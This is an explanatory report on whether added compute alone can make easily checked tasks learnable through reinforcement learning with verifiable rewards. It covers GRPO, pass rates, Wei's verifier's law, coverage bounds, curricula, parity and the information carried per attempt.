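# Whether more compute alone can make easily checked tasks learnable for AI

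## What it means for a task to be checkable but hard to learn

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains AI language models on tasks whose results a computer can judge. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem. A program, the checker, compares the final answer with the known one, and training then makes successful attempts more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gave the method its name. A year later, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" in making a language model (quoted in Willison, 2025). This stage follows pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text.

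RLVR needs tasks whose answers can be checked easily and reliably. Researchers usually call these tasks "verifiable", which means the same as "checkable" here. A checkable task may still not be learnable, meaning that a given model, under a given training method, can't improve on it at an affordable cost. The model may succeed so rarely that training has nothing to reinforce, or it may succeed occasionally and still not improve.

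People disagree about whether a developer can close that gap just by buying more computation ("compute"). One side says yes, given a large enough budget, with figures running up to trillions of dollars. Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, explains that the idea appeals to AI companies because once a program does the grading, computing power becomes the main limit on how long a model can train. The other side says that the number of attempts, and the cost of good feedback on them, grow faster than any budget. Relatedly, Toby Ord argues in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that pretraining gives a model something to learn from at every token (a word or part of a word), while reinforcement learning gets far less information out of the same effort.

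### How a model learns from a checker

RLVR commonly uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used it to train the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

In a round of GRPO, the model writes k separate attempts at answering a question. The attempts differ because the model picks each token at random, using probabilities it computes. The checker gives each attempt a 1 or a 0. For mathematics, DeepSeek's checker took the final answer from a marked place in the text and compared it with the answer key. For programming problems, it ran the code against test cases. The algorithm then turns each score into an "advantage" by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It adjusts the model's parameters to make tokens in attempts with a positive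 advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. A cap on the size of each adjustment and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model keep the process stable.

The score here is an outcome reward, one number for the whole attempt, so a useless detour in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the decisive step. Older methods also train a second network to estimate how well the model should be expected to do on a question. GRPO instead compares each attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts at the same question. Because that average is the only baseline, developers who use GRPO often draw far more attempts per question, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

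If one of k = 8 attempts succeeds, the average score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure about −0.38. The update pushes the model strongly towards the success and weakly away from each failure. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the general result that the advantages in a group always sum to zero and that only questions with mixed results contribute to learning.

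Learning therefore depends on the pass rate p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. The chance that a group of eight attempts contains at least one success, called pass@8, is 1 − (1 − p)^8. Replacing 8 with k gives pass@k.

| Pass rate p | Groups of 8 with at least one success | Average number of attempts until such a group turns up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 8 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 14 |
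| 0.01 | 7.7% | 104 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | about 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 8 in a million | about 1 million |

Larger groups help less than one might hope. DeepSeek drew 64 attempts per question in *DeepSeekMath*. At p = 0.01, a group of that size has a 47% chance of containing a success, compared with 7.7% for a group of eight, but it takes eight times as much compute. When successes are rare, a developer gets roughly p successes per attempt, however the attempts are grouped.

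A real training run gives a sense of scale for the bottom row of the table. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reinforcement learning only, using 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. If DeepSeek had spent all of them on a single task with a pass rate of one in a million, it could have expected about five successes, assuming the model didn't improve along the way. In the actual run, the model started with a much better chance of success. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, it scored 15.6% before reinforcement learning and reached 77.9% during it.

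Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, uses the term "dead zone" for problems on which practically every group of attempts fails. Such problems were common in his set of hard mathematics problems, where a model trained with ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% even with 16 tries at each. He also notes that problems just outside the dead zone still give a weak learning signal, because its strength varies roughly as p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, and peaks when p is one half. He says this is an intuition that matches earlier experiments, not a proof. No amount of sampling helps if the pass rate is exactly zero, but that is unusual because a language model gives almost any string of tokens some tiny probability. The argument that more compute is enough relies on this, and its strength depends greatly on whether that probability is one in a thousand or one in 10^30.

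To reduce waste, many developers discard the groups with uniform results and draw new questions. This saves updates but, as Beliaev observes, cannot produce a correct attempt where the model has none. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) starts from a case with k = 8 in which a hard question gets no correct attempt while an easy one uses more attempts than it needs. Moving attempts from easy questions to hard ones reduces this waste. It will help with a question that has a pass rate of one in a hundred, but will do very little for one in a million. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a strong negative correlation (r = −0.86) between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the model's relative performance at different stages of training. The correlation is suggestive at most, since a weaker model would fail on more problems anyway.

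*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians that shares its title with the textbook, compares RLVR with the earlier practice of training on human preferences. Preference training was difficult because human judgments are noisy and subjective. A checker removes most of the noise, but according to the survey, the problem of exploration and rare events remains.

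Rare success is not the only obstacle, because a model can sometimes solve a problem during training and still not learn to solve it reliably. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) trained three models with between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They studied the hard problems, which a model solved less than 10% of the time at the start. They classed a hard problem as unlearnable if the model produced correct attempts during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end. Depending on the model, between 17% and 30% of the hard problems met this definition in all three independent runs. Among the hard problems that yielded any correct attempts, about half were unlearnable. The exact shares are weak evidence about larger systems, because the models were small and the 10% threshold is, as the paper acknowledges,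 fairly arbitrary.

### Verifier's law and its fifth condition

The AI researcher Jason Wei gave a well-known statement of the optimistic view in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025). He pointed out that many tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. His "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". The LessWrong post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a version of this idea as the standard explanation for why AI systems program impressively but lag on work whose quality is harder to judge.

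Wei breaks "easy to verify" into five conditions. People agree on what a good solution is (objective truth). A checker can judge a solution within seconds, and it can judge many solutions at the same time. Its verdicts closely match the solutions' real quality (low noise). It is also easy to rank many solutions to the same problem by quality (continuous reward). Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), proposed a similar test, which is that a training environment must allow fresh attempts, allow many of them, and reward each one automatically.

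Most of these conditions concern the checker or the environment, whereas the pass rate depends on both the model and the task. A formal proof of an open conjecture could satisfy Karpathy's test and the first four of Wei's conditions, because proof-checking software is fast and exact, even if the model trying to write the proof succeeds once in a billion attempts or never. Of the conditions, only continuous reward helps with this difficulty. If a checker gives a higher score to a slightly less bad attempt, the model can learn something from a group of eight failures.

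Wei concedes that most benchmarks fail this last condition, since a solution to one of their problems is simply right or wrong. He proposes averaging the pass/fail results over many examples. The average is continuous and useful for comparing two models or two stages of a training run, but it doesn't meet the condition, which was about ranking solutions to a single problem.

A worse difficulty is that averaging scores across problems doesn't help when every score is zero. Suppose one version of a model has a pass rate of one in a million on every problem in a set, and another has a pass rate of one in ten thousand. If each makes 1,000 attempts across the set, about nine times in ten both will average exactly zero, and the scores will not show that one version is a hundred times better. Averaging works when the set includes problems that the model can already solve some of the time. A defender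 of Wei could say that real training sets nearly always include such problems, and that a skill learned on them may raise the pass rate on harder ones. That is a reasonable hope, but it is a claim about how skills transfer between tasks, and it does not follow from the tasks being checkable.

Whether the law holds also depends on what "possible to solve" means. A computer can instantly test any guess at a 128-bit encryption key, but there are about 3 × 10^38 candidates and a wrong guess gives no hint about the right one. If "possible" means only that a solution exists, the key is a counterexample to the law. If it means that someone could find the solution with feasible effort, the law survives, but it then assumes most of what the two sides disagree about.

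As evidence, Wei points out that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to verify. This impressive record supports his claim, but benchmarks are a selected sample. Most of their problems come with an answer key because a person has already solved them, so they were known to be "possible to solve" from the outset. In the same essay, Wei makes the more careful prediction that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions. Most of the tasks in dispute here meet only four of those conditions.

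### Solving one problem and learning a skill

Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes candidate solutions to a problem, scores them with a checker and builds on the best. One such problem is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side 1. The reward is continuous because a slightly smaller outer hexagon is a slightly better answer, so the search can start with a poor arrangement and gradually improve it.

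Wei adds that a system of this kind may "overfit" to its one problem without harm, since nobody needs it to solve any other. Kim, in *Rethinking Verifiability*, draws a general distinction between AlphaEvolve, which searches for a solution to a particular problem, and RLVR, which looks for a policy, a way of responding to problems in general, that has to work on problems outside the training set. Kim says both can be described as search, since training in effect searches through possible policies for one that passes all the checks.

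A single success is much more useful in search than in training, because search needs only one. At a pass rate of one in a million, a developer who can run a few million attempts will very probably find a solution. In training, a million attempts produce about one group with a mixed result, and so about one small update. That update may reinforce a lucky guess. Even if the model comes to solve that problem every time, it may have learned only the answer. Chen and colleagues mention what seems to be an example. When they prolonged training, the reward on some of their unlearnable problems rose sharply while performance on the validation problems dropped.

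A task can also be checkable during training but not when someone wants it solved, because the checker used in training can rely on what Kim calls privileged information, such as an answer key. A new competition problem comes without a key, and verifying an answer to it is nearly as hard as finding one. Search on an unsolved problem therefore needs a checker that works without a key, which the hexagon puzzle has but most competition problems lack.

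### What the attempts cost

A simple identity ties these quantities together:

total cost = attempts needed × (cost to produce an attempt + cost to check it) + cost of building the task

Producing an attempt takes nearly nothing but compute. Following earlier work, Beliaev counts about two arithmetic operations per model parameter to generate a token, and about six more to learn from it. The operations used to generate a failed group of attempts are wasted. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^15 operations to generate one attempt of 10,000 tokens.

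Checking can cost almost nothing, as with an answer key, or it can make up most of the total cost. Toner warns against confusing "easy to verify" with "has a definite answer". Whether a certain reaction will yield a certain chemical has a definite answer, but somebody has to run the experiment to find it. Human graders cost money and also take time, which is a bigger problem for a company in a hurry. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* separates tasks that are expensive to verify from other hard-to-verify tasks, and expects AI to automate the expensive ones much sooner. That makes sense in terms of the identity, since a bigger budget can cover a high price per check, at least while the number of checks stays moderate.

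Building the task includes writing the problem and the answer key or tests. Wei notes that doing work in advance can make a task much easier to check. For example, a programming problem with thorough test cases doesn't need a human to check each solution. This work moves expense from the bracket, where it is multiplied by the number of attempts, to the last term, where it is counted once.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt costs ten cents to produce and nothing to check. At a pass rate of one in a million, the first success costs about $100,000. At one in 10^12, it costs about $100 billion. A trillion dollars would pay for 10^13 attempts, which is far too few for a task with a pass rate of one in 10^20. If each check requires a $1,000 laboratory experiment, the first success on the one-in-a-million task takes about a million experiments and costs about a billion dollars.

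More compute allows more attempts, so the fact that a task needs an enormous number of them is not yet an objection to the argument from compute. Optimists propose to cover the sample cost, meaning the number of attempts needed times the cost of producing one, by spending more. The two sides disagree about how fast that cost grows as tasks get harder, for instance as they get longer. If the number of attempts doubles when a task becomes twice as hard, a rich developer can keep up for a long time. But if each extra step in the task multiplies the number of attempts by ten, a developer must spend ten times as much to add one step.

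### Two readings of "compute alone"

People who argue over whether compute alone is enough often mean different things by "more compute". The literature has no settled terms for these meanings, so this report calls them "narrow" and "broad". On the narrow reading, more compute allows more attempts, while the base model (the model before reinforcement learning), the tasks, the checkers and the training method all stay the same. On the broad reading, compute may also go toward a larger base model and new tasks and checkers made by AI systems.

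Under the narrow reading, the starting pass rate in the cost identity is fixed, and the question is whether the developer can afford the number of attempts it implies. Under the broad reading, the developer can also spend money to change the pass rate. A larger base model may be more likely to give good answers before reinforcement learning begins, and AI-made tasks may supply the easier problems or partial scores without which a group of eight failures is useless for training. The broad claim is much easier to defend but harder to test, because a developer who buys a better starting model and better tasks has changed several things at once, and may have relied on human expertise that no amount of compute would have supplied.

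Experiments by Chen and colleagues bear differently on the narrow and broad claims. When they raised the group size to 64 on their unlearnable problems, the gap between these and the learnable problems remained, which is evidence against the narrow claim for those small models. After extensive mid-training, a stage of further training on selected text between pretraining and reinforcement learning, the parameter changes that would help with a hard problem agreed much better with those that would help with the other problems. Such agreement is only a sign that a problem might become learnable, so this evidence is indirect. It fits the broad claim if compute can also provide the text for mid-training.

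## Theory: how many attempts a rarely solved task needs

On average, a task with a pass rate of p takes 1/p attempts per success. Making 1/p attempts gives only a 63% chance of at least one success, and a 95% chance takes about 3/p. That difference is small, and the argument about compute depends on how fast p falls as tasks get harder. The usual reason to expect p to fall very fast is that a model can go wrong at many points in a long task.

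### A task of many steps

If a model gets each of a task's H steps right with probability 0.9, independently of the other steps, and any mistake makes the attempt fail, its pass rate is 0.9^H. The table gives the expected number of attempts per success for this model and two more reliable ones.

| Steps (H) | 90% reliable per step | 95% reliable per step | 99% reliable per step |
|---|---|---|---|
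| 50 | about 190 | 13 | 1.7 |
| 100 | about 38,000 | about 170 | 2.7 |
| 200 | about 1.4 billion | about 29,000 | 7.5 |
| 300 | about 53 trillion | about 5 million | 20 |

If each attempt costs $1, an assumed round number, a success with the 90% model costs $38,000 on the 100-step task, $1.4 billion on the 200-step task, and $53 trillion on the 300-step task. A budget of $1 billion covers tasks of just under 197 steps, and $1 trillion covers just over 262. Multiplying the budget by 1,000 adds only about 66 steps, whatever the starting budget.

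The estimate of 1/p attempts assumes that the model doesn't change before its first success. This is reasonable at the start of training, since under GRPO the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Once some attempts succeed, the model may improve, and later successes would then take fewer attempts. So 1/p estimates the attempts needed for a first success, not the total needed to learn the task, but a developer who can't run enough attempts to get that first success never reaches the faster stage.

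Per-step reliability affects the reachable task length much more than the number of attempts does. If each step succeeds with probability s, N attempts yield one expected success on a task of ln N / (−ln s) steps, which is roughly ln N divided by the error rate 1 − s when errors are rare. Halving the error rate therefore about doubles the task length reachable with the same number of attempts. Doubling the length through more attempts alone requires squaring their number, for example from 38,000 to 1.4 billion.

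Raising reliability from 0.9 to 0.95 cuts the 300-step task from 53 trillion attempts to about 5 million. Suppose this takes a base model with ten times as many parameters, so that each attempt uses ten times as much compute. The developer still needs about a million times less compute for attempts, and can put some of the saving towards training the larger model. So the example counts against the narrow reading of "compute alone" and in favour of the broad one. It doesn't show how much compute a better base model takes to train, or whether ten times the parameters would halve the errors.

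The example also assumes that all steps are equally hard. Suppose instead that a 300-step task has 299 routine steps, each 99% reliable, and one step that the model gets right once in a billion tries, perhaps because it needs an unusual idea. The expected number of attempts is then about 20 billion. Making the routine steps perfect would reduce that to a billion. A generally better model would need fewer than a billion attempts only if it were also better at the rare step.

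### What error recovery changes

Real models can often go back and fix a mistake, which can greatly reduce the number of attempts a task needs. Suppose the 90% model detects some of its errors as it makes them and redoes the step each time. If it detects half of them, it gets 94.7% of steps right, and the 300-step task needs about 11 million attempts instead of 53 trillion. If it detects nine in ten, it gets 98.9% of steps right, and the task needs about 28 attempts. If it detects every error, it always finishes, after about 333 tries at individual steps. The number of tries then grows in proportion to the length of the task rather than exponentially.

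Two things limit how much a model gains from correcting its errors. Some mistakes can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file. The calculation also treats noticing an error as independent of making it. This is optimistic, because a model that takes a wrong step out of a false belief will tend to approve the step for the same reason.

A developer can also catch mistakes from outside the model, by checking partial answers during training. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, calculate how much this could reduce the number of checks in a simplified setting where the language model must produce the one correct response to each prompt, a string of n tokens with V options for each token. With an outcome reward, the number of checks needed can grow like V^n in the worst case. If the response is instead checked after every token to see whether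 it is right so far, that term falls to about n × V. For 10 tokens with 10 options each, the term falls from 10 billion to 100. As with self-correction, the learner has to redo only one step after a mistake, not the whole attempt.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also ran a small simulation with 128 tokens and 32 options per token. The prompts came in 32 clusters, and for four of these the base model gave the correct response a probability below one in 10^12. Outcome rewards left that probability at practically zero through 4,000 updates of 1,024 attempts each, while token-by-token rewards raised it. They assume that accurate step-by-step rewards are available and leave open how a system could learn to give them. For many tasks, only the final answer is easy to check. A developer who builds a checker for partial answers has changed the feedback, which falls outside the narrow reading of "more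 compute alone".

### The coverage bound

The H-step example assumes that the developer simply samples attempts until one succeeds. A better algorithm might find rare successes sooner. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) prove a limit on how much such an algorithm can help.

In this setting, a learner starts from a base model and looks for a policy whose reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the base model, is close to the highest possible. A number β sets the weight of the penalty, and a smaller β allows more drift. The responses that the learner sends to the checker are counted separately from the responses that it samples. It can obtain a response only by sampling it from a model. The limit applies even if the learner can sample from any adjusted version of the base model.

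In the adjusted versions, the model computes d numerical features of each response, and training sets a weight for each feature. A response's new probability is its probability under the base model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the weighted sum of its features, then rescaled so that all probabilities sum to one. This form covers a network in which training changes only the last layer.

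The central quantity is the coverage coefficient:

C = the largest value, over all prompts x and responses y, of (probability of y under the best policy) / (probability of y under the base model)

If the best policy gives a correct proof a probability of one half and the base model gives it one in a million, C is at least 500,000. A high C means poor coverage. When the best policy puts nearly all its probability on a single correct response, C is close to 1/p.

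The theorem concerns any algorithm that works on every problem of this kind with a coefficient of at most C and at most Y possible responses. With rewards scaled to lie within a range of 1, such an algorithm must do one of two things. Either it sends at least Y/8 responses to the checker, or the number of responses it samples is at least of the order of

min { C, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2) }

The first option is hopeless for text, because there are about 10^100 strings of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. In the second, the term with β reflects the penalty, which stops the best policy from straying too far and so keeps C below e^(1/β). The term with d is what a blind search through the possible weights would require, and it stops mattering when the model has many features. The learner then has to draw about as many samples as the coverage coefficient C, or at least as many as the penalty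 term requires if that is smaller.

In the proof, only one response among many has a high reward, and the base model gives it a low probability. Adjusting the weights makes that response likely only if the new weights point almost exactly in the right direction. A learner can either guess directions until one works, which takes a number of guesses exponential in d, or sample from the base model until the response turns up by chance, which takes about C samples.

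The theorem concerns the number of samples, and the number of checks can be much lower. Foster and colleagues present an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that draws many responses but sends one to the checker only if its features differ enough from those of responses already checked. It then fits a reward predictor to the results and uses it to pick out promising samples. The number of checks does not grow with C, although the number of samples still does. The cost of checking in the cost identity therefore no longer has to scale with the number of attempts. This could save a lot where each check is a $1,000 experiment, but it saves little where checking is nearly free, the case that optimists about compute usually have in mind. The algorithm also works only if the reward is a simple function of features that the model already computes.

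The theorem's assumptions limit how far it applies to real training. It is a worst-case result, so some problem in the class is this hard, but a given problem may be much easier. Its proof uses a single prompt, so the learner has no easier problems to practise on. Real training changes all of a network's layers and can create new features, which the theorem's setup excludes. The base model is also fixed, so the theorem limits what a developer can achieve with more attempts, but not what a better base model could do.

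Foster and colleagues describe a way to avoid the bound. If the best policy has the same simple form at every token, and the learner can restart from any partial response, the computation needed depends on a coverage coefficient for single tokens. That coefficient can be 2 or less where the coefficient for whole responses is 2^H or more. The H-step example shows the same contrast, since the ratio is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, for one step and (1/0.9)^300, or about 53 trillion, for 300 steps. But the extra assumption is strong, because it implies that the value of a half-finished response is a simple function of features the model already has, which effectively gives the learner partial credit. Foster and colleagues call this result a proof of concept.

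Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove a similar bound in a different way. If the base model gives the correct response to a prompt with probability α, a standard training method can make that response nearly certain using a number of checks that grows like 1/α, and no method does much better in the worst case. This matches the simple 1/p estimate, but the proof shows that learning the task, not just finding one success, can take about that many checks.

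Their further results concern the base model. Pretraining on labelled examples (prompts with full correct responses) reduces the average error in inverse proportion to the number of examples. Using outcome rewards to push the error well below that level can take a number of checks exponential in the length of the response. They also prove that, in the worst case, no pretraining method can leave the base model with even a modest chance on the prompts it gets wrong. With too few examples, the model does no better than random guessing on the remaining prompts, and with enough examples it already gets them right, so reinforcement learning has little to add.

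In this simplified setting, more pretraining helps and more reinforcement learning doesn't. This supports the broad reading only partly, because a developer can't buy labelled examples of solutions that nobody has found. The result also describes the worst case for a linear model with exactly one correct response per prompt, whereas a real mathematics problem usually has many acceptable solutions.

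### The flat region, and what easier problems do

The bounds so far describe how long a learner waits for a success. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task on which the model succeeds at a steady rate but learns almost nothing from its successes.

The task gives the model one of m starting states and a list of L moves, and the model must name the final state. Like turns of a Rubik's cube, each move is simple but the order matters. The model is a very small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It can already apply a single move almost perfectly, and the part that does this stays frozen. Reinforcement learning has to teach it to find the right move in the list at each step, with a reward of 1 if the final state is correct and 0 otherwise.

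They prove that training succeeds for lists up to a certain length, which depends on the frozen part. For lists more than twice that long, they prove that training starts in an "exponentially flat region", where the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each change to the parameters, shrinks exponentially as L grows. The model still earns a reward in about one attempt in m, however long the list is. But these attempts go wrong along the way and reach the right final state by luck, so rewarding them gives the model almost no information about which move to pick.

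A flat gradient is a worse problem than a low pass rate. Huang and colleagues analyse the exact average gradient, as if every update drew on unlimited attempts, so a small sample doesn't cause the flatness. More attempts per update would only give a better estimate of a number that is almost zero. A developer who looked only at the pass rate would see a steady one in m and could easily conclude that the task was within reach.

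The paper shows that, under some conditions, the learning signal for a list of L moves is proportional to Δ^L × (1 − Δ), where Δ is the margin between the probability of the correct next state and that of an unrelated one. With Δ at 0.5, the expression is about 0.016 for five moves and about 10^−14 for 45 moves. The first factor shrinks exponentially with the number of moves, as in the H-step example. The second makes the signal fade as the model masters the task, much as Beliaev's p(1 − p) does.

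Two changes get the model out of the flat region. One is to show it the correct intermediate states and train it to predict each from the one before, which Huang and colleagues prove works well beyond the critical length. The other is to keep the outcome reward and mix short lists with long ones. The model learns the short lists first, which makes it better at finding the right move and raises Δ on longer lists until they also give a usable signal. Huang and colleagues call this an "implicit curriculum", since no one has to schedule the order in which the model learns the lengths.

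How smoothly the model learns from the mixture depends on the ratio R between successive lengths. If R is very large, the model masters one length and then spends a long time with almost no reward on the next, before improving suddenly. If R is a moderate constant, the model starts to improve on the next length while it is still learning from the shorter one, and the wait is much shorter. Leaving aside factors common to both cases, the wait grows like m^(c−1) for large ratios and at most like m^(cR/(c+R) − 1) for moderate ones, where c is a constant set by the frozen part of the model. With c = 10 and R = 2, the exponents are 9 and about 0.7. In theory, a mixture with large gaps is still far better than long lists alone, because even the longer wait is not exponential in L. In practice, the longer wait may outlast any training run. When Huang and colleagues trained language models on multiplication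 using a mixture with large gaps, performance on the hardest problems stayed at zero throughout.

The same idea can make long versions of the H-step example learnable. A model with 90% reliability per step solves a 20-step version 12% of the time, so it can start learning there. If practice raises its reliability to 95%, it will solve a 60-step version about 5% of the time. At 98% it can begin on 150 steps, and at 99% on 300, again with pass rates of about 5%. The pass rate never falls below 4% during this training, although the original model would solve the 300-step version only about once in 53 trillion attempts. This doesn't require the broad reading of "compute alone" if the fixed set of tasks already contains the shorter versions.

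The theory assumes that easy and hard versions of a task use the same skill, and this assumption is its main weakness as a guide to real tasks. In the setup Huang and colleagues study, short lists teach everything that long lists require, and the AI can do each individual step from the start. They acknowledge that hard real-world problems may require rarer skills than easy ones, or may arise in quite different contexts. A thousand short proofs may teach a model to write longer proofs of the same kind without containing the idea needed to resolve an open conjecture.

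### Keys and parity

Some tasks have no partial credit and no easier versions that help. The clearest example is guessing a 128-bit encryption key, the possible counterexample to Wei's law. With idealised encryption, which has no shortcut past guessing, a guesser has to try half of all possible keys on average. At a trillionth of a dollar per guess, a trillion dollars would buy 10^24 guesses, with a chance of success of about 3 in 10^15. A budget 1,000 times larger would give the same chance against a key only ten bits longer.

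A curriculum that starts with short keys does not help either. A model that finds a thousand of them by luck has learned a thousand unrelated numbers and is no more likely to find the next key than before. The hidden response in the proof by Foster and colleagues works much like a key, with the base model determining how many candidates are worth trying. The claim is slightly weaker for real ciphers than for the idealised lock, because nobody has proved that real ciphers have no shortcut. People rely on them because long efforts to find a practical shortcut have failed.

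A less obvious case is parity, which is whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd or even. A program can check an answer instantly, and a model that guesses at random is right half the time. But flipping any one bit changes the answer, so a rule that uses only 49 of 50 bits is also right exactly half the time. A model that has worked out most of the rule therefore gets no more reward than one that has worked out none of it.

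*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work on this problem. Researchers believe that standard neural networks need exponentially many examples to learn parity from the final answers alone. The difficulty comes as much from the training method as from the task. Even if the rule depends on an unknown subset of the bits, ordinary linear algebra can recover it from little more than 50 error-free examples of 50 bits each. Gradient training can't recover it from so few examples, because it needs small improvements in the rule to produce small improvements in the score.

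Tsilivis and colleagues then show that small transformers can learn the parity of 50-bit strings when only a quarter of the training examples include worked steps, which give the running parity after each bit. The rest give only the answer. After about ten million pretraining examples, the models' most likely responses were still no more accurate than chance. Reinforcement learning then raised their accuracy to 100% within a small number of further examples, provided pretraining had gone on for long enough.

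By the end of pretraining, a model works through the steps in about a quarter of its responses and gets those right. In the rest, it guesses and is right half the time. Training on the correct attempts keeps all of the worked responses but only half of the guesses, so the odds of a worked response double with every round. Once its share passes one third, the worked response becomes the model's most likely one. Reaching that point takes nine rounds when one response in a thousand is worked at the start, and 19 when one in a million is.

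For a simplified model, and with a checker that verifies the worked steps as well as the answer, Tsilivis and colleagues prove that this process learns parity efficiently unless worked examples are exponentially rare in the pretraining data. Only the number of rounds grows so slowly, because each round needs more samples when worked responses are scarce. The result parallels the coverage bound, but for a method instead of an answer, since reinforcement learning could make the method common only because the pretrained model already used it occasionally.

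Keys and parity prove that a given training method can fail to learn a task even when the checker is exact and instant. For an idealised lock, every method fails. These examples don't show how many useful tasks are like this. Cryptographers design ciphers so that a nearly correct key reveals nothing, and theorists study parity because partial rules fail on it. Few people who write software or prove theorems work on problems that were deliberately made hard.

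Many useful tasks offer partial credit or let people create it. Proof-checking software gives no credit for a proof with one gap, but a mathematician can split the theorem into lemmas and check each one separately. Tasks are harder when all credit depends on one part, such as a single unexpected construction in a proof. A model could do everything else well and still get no credit until it found that construction, and no theorem establishes how often useful tasks have such a part.

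## Theory: how much a model can learn from each checked attempt

More attempts help only if the model learns from them, and information theory shows that there is a limit to how much it can learn from each one. The limit is low when the checker reports just pass or fail, and some critics of the compute argument see this as a separate reason to doubt that more attempts will be enough.

### The most that a pass or a fail can carry

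Information theory measures an outcome by how surprising it is. An outcome with probability q carries log2(1/q) bits, so a fair coin toss carries one bit and a one-in-eight event carries three. For a model with pass rate p, a pass carries log2(1/p) bits and a failure log2(1/(1 − p)). Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average per attempt, known as the binary entropy of p:

H(p) = p × log2(1/p) + (1 − p) × log2(1/(1 − p))

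| Pass rate p | Bits in a pass | Bits in a failure | Average bits per attempt | Attempts per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.08 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.0014 | 0.011 | 88 |
| 0.000001 | 20 | 0.0000014 | 0.00002 | about 47,000 |

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) shows that this average has a single peak, where the model passes half its attempts (p = 0.5). A group of eight attempts with four passes gives 1 bit of information per attempt, while one with a single pass gives about 0.54. The formula is symmetric, so a model that passes 99% of the time gets as little information from each attempt as one that passes 1% of the time. This matters to a developer who wants to make a model highly reliable at something it can already do.

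At low pass rates, nearly all the information comes from the rare passes. A million attempts at a one-in-a-million task carry about 21 bits in total, and the single expected pass accounts for 20 of those. The entropy calculation is therefore mostly the 1/p rule in different units, so multiplying the two penalties together counts the rarity of passes twice.

Other measures of how much a model can learn from a task have a similar shape. *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) uses p(1 − p), the quantity in Beliaev's rule of thumb, to decide how many attempts each question should get. At p = 0.01, p(1 − p) is 4% of its peak, while the entropy is 8% of its peak. *Knapsack RL* (2025) uses the chance that a group of attempts contains both passes and failures, which also peaks at p = 0.5.

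*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a short proof that the limit applies to what a model learns as well as to what the checker reports. The proof covers policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. In these methods, the update is the attempt's advantage times the direction in parameter space that would make the attempt's tokens more likely. The learner can compute that direction without the checker, so everything the update contains about what the checker rewards must come through the advantage, which carries about one bit if the reward is pass or fail.

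This limit doesn't depend on model size, so a larger model can learn more from an average attempt only if its pass rate is closer to one half. However, Thinking Machines cautions that the limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods. An algorithm that also trained the model to predict what it observes during an attempt, such as the text of an error message, could let it learn much more from each one. That would change the method, so it wouldn't count as "compute alone" in the narrow sense.

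### Ord's comparison with pretraining

During pretraining, a model is corrected on every token, and Toby Ord's essay for Oxford AIGI estimates how much information each correction provides. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits. This falls to about 11 bits once the model has learned how common each token is. For most of pretraining, Ord estimates about 3 bits, because the preceding text makes the next token fairly predictable.

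For reinforcement learning, Ord assumes attempts of more than 10,000 tokens, based on the lengths DeepSeek reported. One pass/fail result then provides less than 0.0001 bits per token, or less than a millionth of a bit per token for tasks that take an AI agent a million tokens. Ord concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per unit of compute by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000. This assumes the ideal pass rate of one half. At a pass rate of one in a hundred, reinforcement learning would provide 12 times fewer bits per token.

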